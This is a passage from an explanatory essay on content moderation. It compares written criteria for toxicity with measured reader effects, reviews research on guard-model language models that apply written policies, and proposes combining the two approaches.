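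The last two of these four definitions are still about effects. The rules also seem hard to follow, even for Santana and colleagues, who wrote them. One of their four worked examples insults an individual and praises the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. They classify it as hate speech, although it mentions no protected group. They have not yet tested the system on a large collection of texts.

### Giving a language model the rules

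The version of this remedy that takes the least work uses a guard model, a language model that checks texts for violations. Some guard models receive a written policy along with each text and return a verdict, often with a reason. A children's game and a political forum can then use the same model with different policies. When a rule changes, someone can edit the policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining the model. But this is useful only if the model applies the policy it receives rather than the idea of toxicity it learned in training.

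Experiments with older models give reason for caution. For *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had three models label 3,480 comments as toxic or not, with and without the definition that human raters had used:

| Model | Accuracy without definition | Accuracy with definition |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 69.5% | 73.1% |
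| PaLM 2 | 82.7% | 81.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 31.4% | 24.2% |

The definition helped one model and made the other two worse. A program that never flagged anything would have beaten all three, because 82.9% of the comments were not toxic. Across the tasks in the study, definitions nearly doubled the length of the prompts, which raises the cost of labelling.

That result may have been due to the wording of that particular definition. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested the effect of wording more systematically in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They found 14 building blocks in 20 existing definitions, such as a list of protected characteristics or a statement that hate speech can be implicit. They then wrote new definitions that differed only in which blocks they contained, and tested them on three small models. More detailed definitions reduced missed hate speech in some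 cases and false alarms in others, depending on the model and the dataset. A policy writer therefore can't know whether an extra sentence will make a model stricter or more lenient without testing it.

Newer models follow instructions much better, but they still don't always apply written criteria correctly. Yue and Vance's more specific questions reduced Claude Haiku's bias against the word "you", but explicitly telling the model that addressing someone isn't toxic made its false trend worse.

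A guard model's reasons may be unreliable too. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked three Llama models and a Ministral model whether texts were toxic and why. If a model answered "toxic", they gave it each of its reasons separately and asked whether that reason was enough. If it answered "not toxic", they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the model needed another reason. The models' first explanations were plausible, but their later answers were often inconsistent with those explanations.

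That test assumes that any single reason is enough to make a text toxic, which is doubtful. Sarcasm and a remark about someone's weight might each be harmless alone but cruel together. Still, a user appealing a removal shouldn't have to rely on a reason that the model's next answer would contradict. Before using a policy, a platform should at least compare the model's verdicts with those of people who have studied the same policy.

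### Criteria and measured effects compared

The two approaches differ on five practical points:

| | Written criteria | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must observe | The message and whatever else the rules mention | The reactions of readers, including silent ones |
| Agreement | High with detailed guidelines, low with a short definition | Readers may truly differ, so disagreement is part of the result |
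| Context | Only what raters can see and the rules cover | Whatever influenced the readers, even if nobody recorded it |
| Cost | Writing the rules, then minutes per rater | Many readers per message, or enough replies |
| Changing norms | Someone must rewrite the rules | New reactions reflect new norms, but old measurements go out of date |

Applying written criteria can take much less time than measuring effects. Kennedy and colleagues' raters took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments, just under two minutes each. At that rate, four raters would need about 125 hours in total to each label 1,000 comments, while measuring skin conductance for the same number would take roughly 1,000 hours in a laboratory. Asking readers how upset they are would be much faster than the laboratory work, and counting negative replies could be faster than applying criteria.

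Whether a measure should follow changing norms depends on its purpose. If researchers apply the same guidelines to comments from 2016 and 2026 and find more violations in the later ones, the comments have changed. If readers in 2026 report more distress than readers did in 2016, the comments may be worse or the readers more sensitive. A historian of online abuse would therefore prefer the fixed guidelines. A moderator who wants to protect today's readers would care about their distress whatever its cause. With fixed guidelines, the moderator might not notice for years that a rule was out of date.

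The best objection to written criteria is that people can apply them consistently and still miss the harm. Suppose a man sends his former partner "Still at the same address?" every night. The message contains no insult, slur or explicit threat, so 20 well-trained raters may all agree that it breaks no rule. Their kappa doesn't measure how frightened she is. A rule about repeated contact would solve this case, but someone first has to notice that it is missing.

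The best objection to defining toxicity by measured effects is that an effect can be measured exactly and still not be a wrong. A polite and truthful review of a restaurant may keep its owner awake. Better measurement would establish the owner's distress more firmly, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to remove the review.

### Combining the two

Each approach is strong where the other is weak, so it makes sense to combine them. The Contextual Stress Framework already requires both a perceived norm violation, *v*, and stress, *s*. A platform could estimate *v* with written criteria and *s* with readers' reports of distress. These invented values show what would happen if it multiplied the two:

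| Message | *v* from criteria | *s* from reports | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crude insult | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The truthful review | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Still at the same address?" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The combined score is rightly low for the review, but it is also too low for the harassment, because the product can't be larger than *v*. Measuring her fear more accurately would not help as long as the criteria don't cover what the man is doing.

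The platform could still use this mismatch to improve its criteria by regularly having people read messages that broke no rule but caused great distress. Many would be bad news or fair criticism. Others would reveal a gap in the rules, such as the lack of one about repeated contact. Adding that rule might raise *v* for the nightly message to 0.8 and the product to 0.72. Nobody could get a message removed merely by being upset.

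Using written criteria departs somewhat from what Berezin and colleagues propose, because the labels then record whether a message breaks the platform's rules, not whether its audience thinks it breaks a norm. For a critical review, a restaurant owner who considers any public criticism an outrage might have a *v* of 0.9 under their framework and zero under the written criteria. Most moderators would probably prefer the zero, but it reflects the owner's reaction less accurately. A platform could reduce the difference by letting each community write its own rules, though *v* would still leave out the views of members who disagree with the majority's norms.

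The combination would also be practical, because raters or a guard model could apply the criteria to every message while the platform surveyed readers about distress for only a small random sample. That sample has to include messages that passed the criteria, since a platform that surveyed only the readers of flagged messages would miss the man's nightly question.
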